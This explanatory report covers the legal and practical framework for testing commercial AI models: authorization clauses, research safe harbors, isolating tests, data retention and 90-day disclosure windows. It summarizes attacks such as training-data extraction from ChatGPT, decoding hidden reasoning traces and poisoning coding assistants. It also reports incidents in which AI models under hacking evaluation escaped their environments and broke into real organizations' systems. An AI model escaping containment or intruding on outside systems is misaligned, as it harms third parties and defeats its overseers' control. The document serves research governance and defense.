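In practice, the penalty researchers have faced is losing their accounts. Reid Southen, an artist, was studying whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted film scenes when the company banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. A group studying jailbreaks had to limit its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The group reported no suspensions when it tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

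## How do lawyers authorize a test, and what does a safe harbor protect?

The lawyers must make sure that the provider's permission comes from someone with the authority to give it and that it covers what the researcher will do.

Suppose a doctoral student at an American university wants to measure the width of a current commercial model, as Carlini's team did with GPT-3.5. An engineer at the provider replies to her email that the idea sounds fine. She shouldn't send 40 million queries based on that reply alone.

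### What her lawyer checks

A researcher's lawyer first has to work out which documents apply, because the provider's terms of service, usage policy and bounty rules may contradict one another. OpenAI's July 2024 bounty rules gave the bounty policy precedence in such conflicts. Anthropic's 2026 bounty rules contain no such provision and don't waive its terms of service. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the rules, which would cover a lawsuit for breach of the terms, but it could still close the researcher's account over the breach.

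The parties must next settle whether the student or her university is legally the researcher. If the student signs alone, only she is liable for a breach. If the university is to be bound, its contracts office normally has to sign, since neither she nor her supervisor can usually commit it. American universities often refuse to let an outside company veto publication, partly because US export rules exempt research that is meant to be published, and a veto can void that exemption. Without it, the university might need a license to share controlled technology with foreign students in the same laboratory.

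A test may also involve other companies' computers, because providers rent servers and some sell their models through other companies' clouds. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy excludes systems that a contractor or service provider owns or runs, "even where under an Anthropic domain," so an Anthropic web address does not prove that Anthropic can authorize a test. The student should send her queries directly to the provider's API, not through a reseller. If she runs her script on a rented server, her lawyer should also read the server company's rules. Tests of AI agents involve more companies, because agents connect to other companies' tools. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires tests of one common type of connection to follow those companies' terms.

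Sanctions can exclude a co-author. Both of Anthropic's policies bar people on US sanctions lists and anyone who lives in a country "that has been sanctioned by the United States Government." The second condition depends on residence, so it would exclude a collaborator in Tehran but not an Iranian student in Boston. The wording is vague, because the United States has imposed sanctions of some kind on many countries and Anthropic doesn't say which ones it means. A team with members abroad should ask Anthropic before testing.

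The lawyer's last concern is publication. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, a researcher keeps a vulnerability confidential until the company's security team authorizes its release, which it aims to do within 90 days. In its 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic says it fully supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it also tells researchers to wait for written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. Invitation-only programs are stricter. OpenAI's biology bounty and Anthropic's safety bounty both require a nondisclosure agreement. A student who has to publish a thesis needs a date after which they can publish if the company hasn't responded.

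### What the provider's lawyer checks

If an engineer tells a student that a proposed test sounds fine, the provider's lawyer will want to know who gave that approval, because an engineer may have no power to waive the company's legal rights. The student could argue that she reasonably believed the engineer spoke for the company, but it would be better not to need that argument. Carlini avoided the problem by asking for written permission from OpenAI's general counsel.

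The US Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017) is a voluntary guide for companies designing a disclosure program. According to the National Law Review's summary, a company should name staff who can say authoritatively what its program allows. It should also describe permitted and forbidden conduct, down to specific techniques and the use of its data, and decide in advance how to treat accidental and malicious violations. The framework concerns published programs, but the same advice suits a private agreement. Precise terms help the company too, since permission to "test the API" might cover extracting a whole layer when the company meant to allow only measuring the layer's width.

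The lawyer also worries about customer data, because the company has promised to keep it confidential, and privacy laws may require the company to notify customers or a regulator if a tester sees it. HackerOne, which sells disclosure programs, argues that clear authorization may help because many privacy laws distinguish authorized from unauthorized access. If that is right, a cautious company has a reason of its own to permit research explicitly.

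The lawyer will also want the agreement to name any secret the test could reveal and restrict its use, because the company has to show that it takes reasonable steps to guard its secrets. If the company let a student extract a secret number from the model and put no limit on what she did with it, a competitor could later cite that as evidence of carelessness.

### A sample authorization

An agreement that addresses both lawyers' concerns could be short. It would need a schedule listing operational details such as the accounts, the model version and the query limits. The clauses below are based on published safe harbors, and a lawyer would have to adapt them to the parties and the local law.

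1. "The Company authorizes the people in Schedule A to perform the test in Schedule B. Its signatory has authority to give this permission." This prevents the company from disowning a promise made by an engineer. It also keeps the student from lending her permission to a friend.
2. "The Company considers the test authorized under applicable anti-hacking laws and will not claim that it unlawfully circumvents a technological measure." This prevents the company from suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) or the anti-circumvention rule in copyright law.
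3. "If the Company's terms of service conflict with this agreement, this agreement prevails, for this test only." Without it, the company could permit the measurement in one document and treat it as prohibited reverse engineering under another. The last four words stop the student from using the waiver for her next project.
4. "This permission covers only systems that the Company owns or controls." The student can't assume that the company has spoken for its cloud host.
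5. "The Researchers will not seek other people's data. If they encounter any, they will stop and notify the Company immediately." This keeps a measurement of the model from turning into a search through customers' files.
6. "The Researchers may determine the model's width but may not reconstruct its parameters. They will keep the width confidential unless the Company releases it or it becomes public through no fault of theirs. Their method, its cost and the fact that it worked are not confidential." The first two sentences protect the trade secret. The exception covers independent rediscovery, so that the student isn't bound to silence about a number another group has published, as happened with GPT-3.5. The last sentence prevents the company from calling the whole paper a secret.
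7. "The Company has 30 days to review a draft and may remove only the information that clause 6 protects. The Researchers may publish after the date in Schedule B." This prevents an unanswered email from working as a veto.
8. "The Company will not suspend the listed accounts for queries that Schedule B permits, and will restore them within two business days if an automated system does so." A promise not to sue is little use to someone who is locked out halfway through a measurement.
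9. "The Company may end this permission by written notice. Testing completed before the notice remains authorized, as does an accidental breach that the Researchers promptly report." The company can stop a test that goes wrong, but it can't turn last month's permitted queries into an offense.
10. "If the parties disagree about whether the Researchers acted in good faith, the person named in Schedule C will decide." This prevents the company from judging its own dispute.
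11. "If anyone else takes legal action over the test, the Company will confirm in writing that it authorized the test." The student would then not have to prove her permission without the company's help.

The provider would probably resist clauses 7 and 10 most. If it refuses to accept an outside decision-maker, the student's lawyer can ask for an objective standard, such as whether a reasonable researcher would have thought the conduct was permitted. A court would then make the final decision.

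### Who decides what good faith means?

Few researchers will get an agreement like this. The rest depend on a safe harbor, in which the provider makes some of the same promises to everyone who follows its published policy.

Anthropic's safe harbor applies to people who "in our sole determination" make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. GitHub reserves the same right to decide. Anthropic softens this condition by saying it will generally presume good faith when a researcher keeps to its rules. A company might want this discretion in case an extortionist follows the letter of the rules. But a researcher who disagreed with Anthropic's decision would have to contest it in the lawsuit that the safe harbor was supposed to prevent.

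HackerOne rejects this approach in its guidance and recommends that protection apply by default to all good-faith research, without depending on terms the researcher accepts when she submits a report. It also says that neither side should decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that the company should not be able to withdraw the protection afterward. HackerOne's definition of good-faith research excludes extortion, so a company doesn't need sole discretion to deal with extortionists. The weak point is that HackerOne tells the two sides to consult best practices if they can't agree, but doesn't say who settles the dispute.

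The rule against retroactive withdrawal matters because policies change. Anthropic promises that vulnerabilities disclosed before an update stay under the earlier policy. Read literally, this means the applicable policy depends on the date of the report, not the date of the test. A researcher who tested in April 2026 under the rules of a program Anthropic later closed, but reported in June, would fall under the new rules.

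The wording of the central promise also differs between safe harbors. Disclose.io offers companies free standard terms, which Bugcrowd (2018) launched with Amit Elazari. OpenAI based its 2024 policy on these terms. HackerOne introduced the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, its standard text for conventional systems, in November 2022. The table compares disclose.io's *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* and HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* with Anthropic's current bounty rules.

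| Promise | Anthropic's bounty | disclose.io | HackerOne Gold Standard | HackerOne AI Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the research authorized | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes no legal action | Yes, if Anthropic finds good faith | Yes, including for accidental violations | Yes | Yes |
| Waives conflicting terms of service | No | Yes, on a limited basis | Yes | Yes, on a limited basis |
| Does not report the researcher | No | Won't support legal action | Yes | Yes |
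| Speaks up if someone else sues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if asked |
| Keeps the account open | No | No | No | No |

A company that promises not to sue has given up its own claim but has not said that the access was authorized, so a prosecutor could still argue that it wasn't. Declaring the research authorized removes something the prosecutor would have to prove. Similarly, the Department of Justice framework says that a clear description of authorized conduct makes a civil or criminal violation of the CFAA much less likely. The framework also says that it gives nobody enforceable rights, so a researcher can't use it to bind the department.

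### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne (2026) announced its AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. HackerOne's older safe harbor statement protects people who test for "a security flaw or vulnerability," which leaves the same gap for studies of bias as the Justice Department's charging policy. The new statement covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in an AI system that the adopting company owns or controls. A company can adopt either statement or both.

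The student's width measurement would probably fit this definition. HackerOne lists some conduct that may not, including exfiltrating sensitive data and reverse engineering to create a competing product. Exfiltration is a problem if she goes on to extract the last layer, because secret parameters are sensitive data. The second example shouldn't affect her because she isn't building a product, but it might affect a researcher employed by a rival AI company. HackerOne advises researchers to ask the company before doing anything that may be inconsistent with the definition.

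The statement covers only research "reported to us while this program is active," so a researcher who finds nothing should probably send in a short report anyway. Adopting a safe harbor also does not change what a program covers, according to HackerOne's guidance. A company could display the AI badge while its own rules still put jailbreaks out of scope, leaving a researcher with two conflicting texts.

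No leading provider appears to have adopted the AI statement. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but HackerOne's record of its May 2026 bounty rules leaves the fields for both safe harbors blank. The blanks are weak evidence that Anthropic hasn't adopted them, since someone may not have filled in the fields. But HackerOne turns on the Gold Standard by default for new programs, and its record of the disclosure program that Anthropic closed that month marks that program as covered. The older program's text also kept Anthropic's "sole determination," which contradicts HackerOne's guidance, so being marked as covered doesn't guarantee that a program's policy matches the standard.

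OpenAI, Google and Microsoft run their public bounties outside HackerOne, so they can't enable its statement through a setting, but they could copy the wording.

### Seven developers in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued for extending safe harbors to AI research. It compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Reid Southen, an artist whom Midjourney had banned, was one of its 23 authors.

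"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" found no company with a full legal safe harbor for research beyond security. Anthropic's and Meta's safe harbors covered only security research, and both companies kept sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its API if researchers reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI came closest. It added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor in late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, but the paper still found the scope unclear.

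The companies were also vague about how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users justification for enforcement decisions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process. The authors knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with the most at Midjourney. They withheld most details of these cases to protect the researchers' anonymity.

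This is good evidence that suspensions happened but poor evidence of how often, because the paper doesn't say how many researchers ran similar tests without trouble. It even describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The paper also acknowledges a bias in the other direction, since it drew on informal discussions with people who had chosen to do this research, which leaves out anyone the rules had scared off. Some of those who went ahead picked milder attacks to avoid repercussions or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts.

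Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments, one of which is a legal safe harbor. Under it, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized, waive any terms that conflict with it, and not bring anti-circumvention claims. The company could not decide alone whether research was in good faith. Researchers would have to respect privacy, avoid disrupting the service, and keep a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

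Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers and give each organization its own API keys, with the organization responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a comparable role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Or the company could run a fair appeals process, in which a researcher would register her affiliation, API key, sensitive topics and timeline in advance. If the company's filters flagged her account, staff could compare her queries with the plan. If they still suspended her, an independent reviewer would ideally hear her appeal, within about 30 days.

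An open letter that called for these protections gathered more than 350 signatures, according to Stanford HAI.

### Would criminals claim the same protection?

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, because the safe harbor depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterward. Somebody who sold a jailbreak or used the model to harm people would not be protected, and the company could still sue.

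That answer works well for the legal safe harbor. Criminals gain almost nothing from a promise that excludes them, and few were holding back for fear of a lawsuit from an AI company.

Judging good faith afterward works less well for the technical safe harbor, because suspending an account stops misuse while it is happening. If a company exempts an account from its filters and the user obtains instructions for a weapon, the user will still have them even if the company later finds bad faith. Theft adds to the danger, because an exempt key would be worth more to thieves like those who took METR's in March 2026.

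Registration in advance reduces this risk, since the company knows who is testing and what to expect. But Longpre and colleagues propose that the company check whether an account belongs to a recognized research institution. A check strict enough to keep out impostors might also have excluded Southen, an independent artist and one of the paper's authors. The appeals route is safer for the company and more open to outsiders, provided the company answers appeals quickly. Longpre and colleagues concede that their proposal needs to address counterarguments more fully and that its trade-offs need more empirical study.

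### What has changed since the proposal

OpenAI's July 2024 rules extended its legal safe harbor to research on "model issues" that follows the policy. Anthropic has started to pay for jailbreaks in its invitation-only program and opened a public bounty for security flaws, but it has kept the clause that Longpre and colleagues criticized most. No public policy from either company contains a general promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

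The nearest thing to a technical safe harbor is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or for publishing the results, which rules out suspending an evaluator's account as punishment.

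In return, the evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. But the company can't use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days, outside exceptional cases such as findings that would materially increase the risk. Anthropic has therefore accepted a deadline for these evaluators that isn't in its public bounty rules.

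The Code helps the doctoral student much less. Each company selects its evaluators by criteria it publishes, and the commitment concerns severe, large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. A company also doesn't have to give access to a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The student could apply, but measuring a model's width doesn't fit the program well, and if she runs the test without being selected, she can't rely on the promise.

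### What no provider can waive

A company can waive only its own legal claims. Longpre and colleagues stress that their legal safe harbor would protect researchers from civil liability but not from prosecution. They ask governments to add that protection through a statute or a stated policy.

Hacking offenses usually depend on whether the owner consented, so the provider's authorization removes most of the case for a charge, even though it does not bind the prosecutor. Authorization does not make conduct lawful when the offense doesn't depend on the provider's consent. In some jurisdictions, for example, it is a crime to knowingly make a model produce certain material, above all sexual images of children, whatever the purpose. A test plan that involves such material needs criminal-law advice before anyone sends a prompt.

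The student could also face claims from third parties, such as a customer whose conversation she exposes or a cloud host whose servers she disrupts. Disclose.io and HackerOne both warn that their safe harbors don't bind third parties. The company promises only to make known that the research followed its policy, which is useful evidence but doesn't cover her legal fees.

An indemnity would do more than a safe harbor, because the company would agree to cover the researcher's costs. None of the standard clauses offers one, and GitHub says it can't defend researchers against third parties. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues' abstract described their proposal as "indemnifying" safety research, although the commitments they drafted contained no promise to pay. The conference version that July, *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), used "protecting" instead.

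## How are tests isolated, and what happens to the data they collect?

If a researcher exposes a third party's conversation, the provider cannot waive that person's legal claims, so the safest test is one that cannot reach such conversations. A researcher can't fully isolate a hosted model, so she has to combine several partial measures.

### Keeping other customers out of the test

She can start on open-weight models, as Carlini's team did. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied an attack on AI coding assistants in which someone makes a harmless-looking change to a shared project, such as renaming a variable, and the assistant then suggests faulty code to a colleague. They repeated their full experiments five times on six open-weight models. On two hosted models, GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they did one full run and five smaller ones because of the cost. This also spared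 the providers a lot of traffic, since an attack on GPT 4.1 took more than 4,000 queries on average in their security benchmark.

Researchers can't learn how a commercial model will behave by testing an attack on open models first. On one set of programming problems, one attack turned between 75% and almost 100% of the open models' correct answers into wrong ones, but only 41% of GPT 4.1's.

When she moves to the live service, she should use only accounts she controls. Štorek and colleagues demonstrated their attack on the live GitHub Copilot product, but in a simulated environment with no other users or traffic, so no real programmer received the faulty code.

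A researcher who uses her own accounts protects other customers' data but not their service, because all accounts share the same servers. Limiting the number and rate of queries protects the service but does little for privacy. A single answer may contain a stranger's password, while the 40 million queries needed to measure GPT-3.5's width may reveal nothing about any customer.

To show that data leaks between accounts, the researcher can plant an invented customer record in one of her own accounts. The record should include a long random string, because a language model could make up a common name and a plausible email address, but not the same thirty random characters. Invented records can prove that a leak exists, but they can't show how many real customers it has affected.

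A provider can also offer a separate copy of the model that no customer uses, as Anthropic does in its invitation-only bounty. That protects customers from overload and exposure. But the copy may have different filters or account controls from the commercial service, so a flaw in one may be missing from the other.

The last measure is to stop testing as soon as there is enough evidence to prove the finding. If a finding requires thousands of answers, the researcher should decide in advance how many she needs.

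### When a model gets out of its test environment

Tests of AI agents also have to contain the model, because an agent can act on outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models broke into real organizations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model got into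 a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside organizations that test the hacking ability of its unreleased models to block internet access by default and to check the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs, and to use a live monitor to end any run that leaves the agreed scope.

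Anthropic also asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." If the second sentence is false, the model may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the exercise. These rules don't apply to ordinary customers, but a student who tests an AI agent could follow most of them.

### What the researcher may keep

Carlini's team deleted OpenAI's parameters under an agreement. Without one, a researcher has to follow the provider's published rules. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, OpenAI's 2024 rules require her to stop, report it, and then delete all copies, so the company receives the evidence before she deletes it.

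Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy is stricter as written, since it forbids researchers to download or retain any data they collect. But Anthropic also asks them to send logs, screenshots and screen recordings, which they can't do without keeping some of that data. The sensible reading is that researchers may keep evidence of a flaw, with other people's data blacked out, until they have reported it. They should ask Anthropic to confirm this if their test depends on it.

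A researcher should plan how to handle data before collecting it. To measure a model's width, for example, she can send meaningless prompts and store only the numbers the API returns, so her files need not contain information about anyone. She should keep the files on one machine and out of email, shared folders and automatic backups, where copies are hard to find later. If she encrypts everything from the start, she can destroy the key at the end, which makes any forgotten copy unreadable.

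The tester also has to be careful about what she sends to other companies. If she asks a hosted AI model to sort her results, the model's provider receives them, and she can't delete them from its logs.

### Decoding strangers' reasoning

These rules are hardest to apply when the finding is about other people's data. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) examines the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide most of this reasoning from customers and return it as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. Programmers sometimes publish records of their sessions with the blocks still in them. The researchers found that anyone with a block could get another model from the same provider to write out its contents.

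Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks to learn what had already leaked. An AI model flagged possible personal information and secrets, and a second automated pass separated the real ones from placeholders. After removing duplicates, the team counted 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. They write that they worked in an isolated, secure environment and deleted the secrets immediately after the automated counting.

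Many of the items came from benchmark tests, in which agents used invented identities. Adding up the paper's categories gives a clearer picture:

| Kind of data | All sessions | Outside benchmarks | Outside benchmarks and only in the hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers and other | 392 | 374 | 35 |

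Outside the benchmarks, the team found 330 personal items and credentials. Decoding exposed nothing new for 301 of them, because they were also readable elsewhere in the published records.

The environment was also less isolated than the description suggests. The decoding had to run on the providers' own models. Three-quarters of the blocks came from OpenAI's models, but the first labeling pass used Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic hosts, so Anthropic's model processed text from strangers' sessions with a competitor's product. The team could delete its own files but not any logs the providers kept.

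The team also kept some of the data it had decoded. The paper's appendices print long extracts from strangers' sessions, some with only the ends of keys and passwords masked. One extract appears to come from a hair salon's accounts and includes several clients' first names. The team could have made the same point with the names and secrets fully masked.

### Could the affected people still be warned?

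Researchers can delete a password and still warn the person who published it, because the warning only has to identify the file. Someone who learns that a session she published contains a live password can change the password and take the file down. A list of web addresses and types of secret would have been enough for these warnings, and much less dangerous to keep than the secrets.

Before publication, the team gave its preliminary findings to the model providers, to Hugging Face, and to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The paper doesn't say whether those findings identified individual files or whether anyone contacted the people who had uploaded them. In a blog post also titled *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov and colleagues sensibly advise users to treat sensitive information in shared reasoning blocks as breached, but this helps only people who see the advice.

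Individual warnings would have been useful even after the providers stopped the attack, because somebody else may have decoded the blocks earlier and most of the secrets were visible without decoding. People like the salon's clients are harder to help, since they can't change their names the way they would change a password. The best anyone could do for them is ask the uploader to remove the file.

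### Was the scan justified?

If OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules applied, they would have prohibited the scan. Anthropic, for example, tolerates access to other people's data only when it is accidental. The paper mentions no special permission.

The team also used an invented person's details, rather than anyone's real secrets, to show that a stranger could read the blocks. It decoded 156 public benchmark runs in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI performed tasks for this person, "Alex Green," and recovered details including Green's name and street address.

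Invented data can't show whether real people are at risk. Panfilov and colleagues found at least one sensitive item in 4.9% of the sessions, which gives providers a stronger reason to act quickly than a hypothetical leak. Some of those items appeared only in the encrypted blocks, so the people who published the sessions had no way to find and remove them.

A smaller scan would have established most of this. If 4.9% of sessions contain a leak, a random sample of 500 would include about 25 leaking sessions and estimate the rate to within roughly two percentage points, while leaving more than 90% of the sessions unread. However, that sample would probably have contained only about two of the 29 personal items and credentials that were hidden from their owners, too few to study. The full scan is therefore defensible as a way to measure that narrower risk, but it would be much easier to defend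 if the team had used it to warn every uploader it could identify.

### What is lost when the data is gone

Deletion protected the people in the logs, but it also made the counts very hard to check. The AI model in the second pass had instructions to count an item as real when unsure, which would tend to inflate the total. But the paper reports second-pass judgments on only 6,950 of the 27,165 blocks flagged in the first pass, which may have lowered it. Outsiders would normally check the counts by relabeling a sample. They can still search the public logs for visible secrets and apply the team's published instructions to other data, but they can't recheck the hidden items because the team deleted them and the providers have since blocked the method of decoding them.

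Funders and universities may require researchers to keep data that a provider wants destroyed. Under US federal grant rules, for example, a university generally has to keep grant records for three years after it submits the final financial report. A researcher should therefore not promise to destroy "all data" within a week, but she can promise to delete the secret parameters while keeping her code, notes and a log of when she sent each query.

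That log matters in a dispute. If the provider accuses the researcher of sending ten million more queries than they had agreed, and she has deleted her records, she has to rely on the provider's. In US federal court, people who reasonably expect a lawsuit also have a duty to preserve relevant electronic records. A researcher who receives a threatening letter should therefore stop deleting and call a lawyer, even if the provider's policy tells her to delete. Deletion clauses should include an exception for this.

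Old records can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for when the records were made. After the intrusion by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR to review. It dated from January, and Anthropic's first search had missed it. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after 90 days, it would probably never have found the incident.

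### Hashes, counts and locked archives

A researcher can delete the data she collected and still keep some evidence of what she found. She can do this with a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash, and altering the file without changing the hash is practically impossible. The researcher can publish the hash of her results on the day of the test, give the file to the provider and delete her own copy. If they later disagree about what she found, the file the provider produces has to match the published hash.

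A plain hash protects short secrets badly. A model's width is a whole number, almost certainly below 100,000, and a laptop can hash every number in that range in about a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the tester should attach a long random string to the number before hashing it. Someone has to keep that string, because the hash can't be checked without it.

Panfilov's team published aggregate counts, which are simpler and expose almost nobody, but other researchers can't correct the mistakes in them. Experiments on open-weight models avoid the problem. Štorek and colleagues released their code, so anyone can rerun the open-weight part of their study on the same models, even though GitHub has since fixed Copilot.

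When the raw data matters, a university, a provider or an independent body can keep it in an encrypted archive and let approved reviewers examine it. Anthropic used a version of this for its incidents, publishing one transcript and giving METR wide access to the others, which it had held back to protect the organizations involved. OpenAI similarly deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion and blocked its researchers from accessing it. However, archives can be stolen, and a provider that holds the only copy controls evidence that may count against it.

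### Who checks that the researcher deleted everything?

Usually nobody checks whether researchers have deleted the data they collected. Neither OpenAI's 2024 rules nor Anthropic's 2025 policy describes a check, and Carlini's and Panfilov's teams are the only sources for what we know about their own deletion. No check could be complete, because an inspector can confirm that a disk is empty but not that nobody copied the data first.

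A provider can ask the researcher for a signed statement of what she deleted and when, and her university's IT staff can confirm that they wiped the machine. These steps make lying riskier, though they don't prove that no copy survives.

A provider that wants more certainty can have the researcher work on company equipment, as METR's embedded staff do at Anthropic, so that the data never leaves the company. But the provider could then delete the results she needs to defend her findings. Before she returns the machine, she should get permission to keep a hash of those results.

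## Where does the 90-day window come from, and does it still fit?

A researcher who has finished her test and dealt with the data still has to decide how long to keep the finding private. AI researchers usually wait 90 days, a period they took from people who look for flaws in installed software. Some of those people are now abandoning the 90-day window because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw before it ends.

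### From 45 days to 90

In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help, because a large organization already finds 45 days hard to meet. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

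The best-known 90-day deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. Before the team existed, its researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors choose when to make flaws public. Project Zero (2019) reports that many flaws took over six months to fix and some were never fixed.

Vendors mostly met the new deadline. From February 2015, Project Zero allowed up to 14 extra days for a fix that was nearly ready. Between then and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days, or about 85%, and another 238 during the extra two weeks. The remaining 60 became public without a patch. These figures show that 90 days was usually enough, but not that vendors needed all of it. Some might have finished sooner under a shorter deadline.

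Project Zero has changed its rules several times:

- **2020:** It tries waiting the full 90 days even when the vendor fixes the flaw early. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* gives the aim as more thorough patches and wider adoption of them.
- **2021:** It adopts "90 + 30." A vendor that meets the deadline gets 30 more days for users to install the fix before the details come out.
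- **July 2025:** It starts to announce, within about a week of each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires.
- **November 13, 2026:** It drops both the 30 days for installation and the 14-day extension. Details now come out 90 days after the report, fixed or not.
- **February 2, 2027:** The deadline falls to 60 days.
- **January 3, 2028:** It falls to 30.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, says language models prompted the latest changes. Attackers can use these models to find flaws faster and to work out almost at once what a patch fixes, so waiting a month after the patch to publish details hides very little. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over each one. It is shortening the deadline in steps because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws,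 and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

AI also weakens two of the team's older arguments. Project Zero had said that publishing a few unfixed flaws gave attackers little help, since turning one of its reports into a practical attack took a lot of skilled work. AI can now do some of that work. When the team began announcing new reports in 2025, Willis (2025) said the notices would not help attackers because they contained no technical details. But Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. This is one person's experience, with software whose code anyone can read. Even so, anyone can learn where to look from Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, which lists flaws in Apple's image-handling software that the team reported on October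 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28.

### A ChatGPT flaw in 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the 90-day window to a hosted AI model in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). On July 11, 2023, they discovered that if they asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, to repeat one word forever, it eventually stopped and wrote something else. Some of the new text was copied word for word from the model's training data.

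To prove this without access to the training data, the team searched nine terabytes of public web text for matches. It counted only passages of at least 50 consecutive tokens, which are very unlikely to match by chance. About $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The team also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorized examples in 16.9% of them.

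The researchers notified OpenAI on August 30, gave it 90 days and published on November 28. Carlini and Tramèr used the same window a few days later, when their team reported the attack on the last layer of OpenAI's models.

The flaw was already 50 days old when OpenAI's 90 days began. In early August, several other researchers had noticed the same odd behavior, and at least one had posted about it publicly. They did not realize that the text came from the training data. Nasr's team hadn't realized it at first either, and confirmed it only on July 31. The team then spent a month preparing a draft paper to send to OpenAI. A short warning at the start of August would have given the company four more weeks to protect people without delaying publication.

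The 90 days were also not enough to protect every copy of the model. After the paper came out, The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* described a test of GPT-3.5 through two services. On OpenAI's own API, the model kept repeating the word, but a version on Microsoft's Azure cloud still broke off and produced unrelated text. The tester could not confirm that this text was training data, so the test shows only that the behavior survived on Azure.

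### Who decides when the time is up?

Nasr's team chose its own publication date, so it could have published in November even if OpenAI had never replied. But under a provider's confidentiality rule, a researcher who gets no reply has to keep waiting.

The 90 days in OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules are only the company's own target for authorizing release. Anthropic affirms researchers' right to publish, but they must wait for its written notice, and it sets itself no deadline for giving one. A researcher who published on day 91 without permission would not necessarily be breaking the law but could lose the legal safe harbor.

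Anthropic's rule also bars researchers from telling a third party even that a flaw exists, so they couldn't post a notice like Project Zero's or ask CERT/CC to step in if Anthropic stopped answering. OpenAI's 2024 rules make only "vulnerability details" confidential, though researchers must use Bugcrowd for any communication about a vulnerability.

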